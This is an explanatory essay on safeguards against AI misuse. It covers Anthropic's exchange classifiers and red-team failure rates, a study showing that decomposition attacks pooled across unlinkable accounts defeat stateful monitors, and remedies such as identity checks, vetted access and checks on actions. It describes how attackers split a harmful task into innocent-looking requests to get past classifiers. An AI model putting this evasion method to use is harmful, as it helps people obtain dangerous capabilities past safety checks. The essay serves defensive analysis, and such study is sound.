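Some answers look harmless when read without the question. "Yes, twice a day" could be about brushing teeth or about a dangerous dose. Anthropic's earlier safeguard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons used one classifier for the user's prompt and another that read only the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced both with an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the conversation that led to it. It checks the text in batches as the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway through.

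Anthropic invited people to try to break each system. The researchers recorded a serious failure when one method of attack got harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
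| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Version for everyday use | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The exchange classifier's failure rate was about half that of the earlier system. This alone is weak evidence, because the old rate would have produced about four failures in 226,000 queries, and getting two could easily be luck. The later versions, which also read the whole exchange, strengthen the case. Together, the three newer systems had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the systems guarded different Claude models and Anthropic changed the test questions and rewards between tests.

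The version for everyday use takes little compute because it first checks every exchange with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity. In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. An earlier Anthropic system had refused 0.38%.

Exchange classifiers restore some of the context that is missing when software examines an answer alone. They don't solve the problem of divided requests, because each question looks as ordinary as its answer. They also have no access to other conversations in which the same person, or someone else, asked for the remaining parts.

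### When separate users pool their answers

Suppose three customers each ask a service one ordinary question. They may be strangers who use the answers in their own work, or partners who combine the answers for a harmful purpose. If the wording, accounts and timing are the same in both cases, the service has identical records, so any rule it applies to them leads to the same decisions.

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on stateful checks, which use a service's records of earlier requests. Those records are the same whether or not users later share their answers, so any score the service computes from them is also the same. A model that understands the requests better therefore doesn't remove the limit. The service would need to know who shares answers with whom after they leave.

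Without that knowledge, stronger blocking costs honest users. Suppose the service can't distinguish an attacker's requests from honest requests for the same information, and each attacker tries once. Let B be the average number of honest requests the service blocks, and D the number it would have to block to stop every attack. The lowest share of attacks that can succeed is then

max(0, 1 − B / D)

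If the service accepts half the cost of complete protection, half the attacks still get through.

To estimate what share of honest requests a defender would have to block, Sun and colleagues used 91 harmful programming tasks that models refuse when asked for the whole task. They also collected 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of code. An ideal defender, who knew exactly what each request provided, had to block 2.2% of the honest requests to stop a quarter of the tasks and 17.5% to stop them all.

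The researchers then tested eight practical monitors, most of which could use requests from every account. They set limits of 1% for blocked look-alikes and 0.5% for other blocked requests. The table compares the best practical monitor within those limits on the main set of tests with three reference cases.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Look-alikes blocked | Other requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
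| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best practical monitor within the limits | 98% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Exact record of what all users together have received | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Monitor that is told who pools answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The third defence treats all users as one person, which is why it stops every attack but also blocks 22% of look-alikes. The fourth uses information that no real service has. Most of the practical monitors were good at distinguishing relevant requests from ordinary traffic, so poor understanding of the requests can't explain why the group did so badly.

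The ideal defender did much better when honest requests came from established groups of users that the service could recognise. It could then stop every attack by blocking about 0.8% of look-alikes. But this held only when each attacker had one attempt, and the advantage shrank as the tests allowed more attempts.

These results are narrower than the paper's title might suggest. They apply to attackers whose accounts the service can't connect. An attacker who does everything from one account leaves a history that a monitor like the one in the 2025 benchmark can examine. The tasks are also synthetic, and the researchers kept only those they could divide. Nobody outside the AI companies has good data on how often real users pool answers, so the 98% is not an estimate of how many real attacks succeed.

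### How many honest requests a service would block

A strict policy can look cheap if the service reports only an average. Let π be the share of honest requests that resemble parts of an attack, m the share of those that the service blocks, and b the share of all other honest requests that it blocks. The overall share is

π × m + (1 − π) × b

Suppose 5% of honest requests resemble attack parts, and the service blocks 20% of those and 0.5% of the rest. Then

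0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.01475

or about 1.5%. Out of a million honest requests, the service would block 14,750. Of these, 10,000 would come from the 50,000 look-alikes and 4,750 from the other 950,000 requests. A chemist or security engineer whose questions often resemble attack parts would lose one of those questions in five, while most people would lose one request in 200. The average of 1.5% describes neither experience.

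Anthropic's rate of 0.05% would mean 500 refusals per million, about a thirtieth as many. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrow range of subjects and don't try to connect separate users, but its rate gives an idea of how many refusals a company is willing to impose on its customers.

Protecting fewer subjects reduces the share of honest requests that are blocked. If only 0.1% of honest requests resembled attack parts, about 0.52% of all honest requests would be blocked at the same rates. Nearly all of the blocked requests would have no connection to the protected subjects. A service that protects only a few subjects can therefore be strict about them without blocking many honest requests, as long as its monitor rarely blocks unrelated ones.

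### Identity checks and vetted access

The limit comes from missing information about users, so a service could try to collect more. The possible remedies Sun and colleagues list include reputation, payment, privacy-preserving credentials and reliable links between accounts, though they note that these can make the service harder to access.

An identity check gives each person one history, so a monitor can examine together requests that would otherwise be spread over several accounts, and a banned user can't simply open a new account. The check doesn't reveal whether two verified users are working together. It also doesn't connect someone's account at one company with their account at another, or with their use of a model on their own computer.

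A stateful check reduces privacy because it needs the content of people's requests as well as their names. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and violent partners, and many would ask less if a company kept those questions with a copy of their passport. A leak of such records could harm people who had done nothing wrong. Identity checks also shut out people who lack the right documents.

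A privacy-preserving credential could reduce some of these drawbacks. An outside organisation would check that someone is a real person and issue a credential that doesn't reveal their name. If each person could get only one, the service could keep one history per person without knowing who they are. The history might still identify them, though, since people often mention their job, town or family in what they write.

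Vetted access places demands on fewer people, because anyone can use the ordinary service and only some sensitive capabilities are limited to people who have shown that they need them, such as staff at a recognised laboratory. In the example above, if vetted users make half of the look-alike requests and the service stops blocking those, the overall share of blocked requests falls from about 1.5% to 1.0%. The vetted users benefit, since one in five of their sensitive questions had been blocked.

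The other half of the look-alike requests would come from people without approval. Students, independent researchers and people in countries with few recognised institutions would find it hardest to qualify, although their reasons may be just as good. A vetted person with a genuine job can also misuse access or pass answers on. Limiting approval to particular tasks and reviewing it regularly would reduce that risk but add paperwork.

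For most subjects, these drawbacks seem to outweigh the benefit. Requiring a passport from everyone who wants help with a spreadsheet would do little to prevent a serious attack. The case for identity checks is much stronger for the few capabilities that could contribute to mass harm, because few people legitimately need them and a single failure could be disastrous.

### Checks on actions

Many harmful plans need an action in the world, such as changing a database, moving money or releasing software. The organisation that runs the affected system can check the action without knowing who asked which chatbot what. The owner of the DecompBench workplace, for example, could have compared the final records with what the company had authorised. Sun and colleagues similarly include restricted tools and sandboxes among their remedies because these limit what an attacker can do with the answers.

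Inside one organisation, approval rules and information-flow control can apply such checks automatically, even if each request looked innocent. Approvers need to see the combined effect of the actions they approve, because a person who approves six small changes one at a time may miss the same pattern the monitors missed.

These checks can intrude less on privacy than storing everyone's conversations, since they cover only people who try to do something consequential. They can still exclude people, as when a bank that holds up unusual payments sometimes delays an honest customer's rent. But explaining one payment is easier than proving that a year of questions about chemistry was innocent.

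The checkpoints protect only against harms that have to pass through them. If the harm requires only knowledge, or can be done on the attacker's own equipment, there may be no later step to check. The provider then has to decide before it answers, without fully knowing what the person already has.
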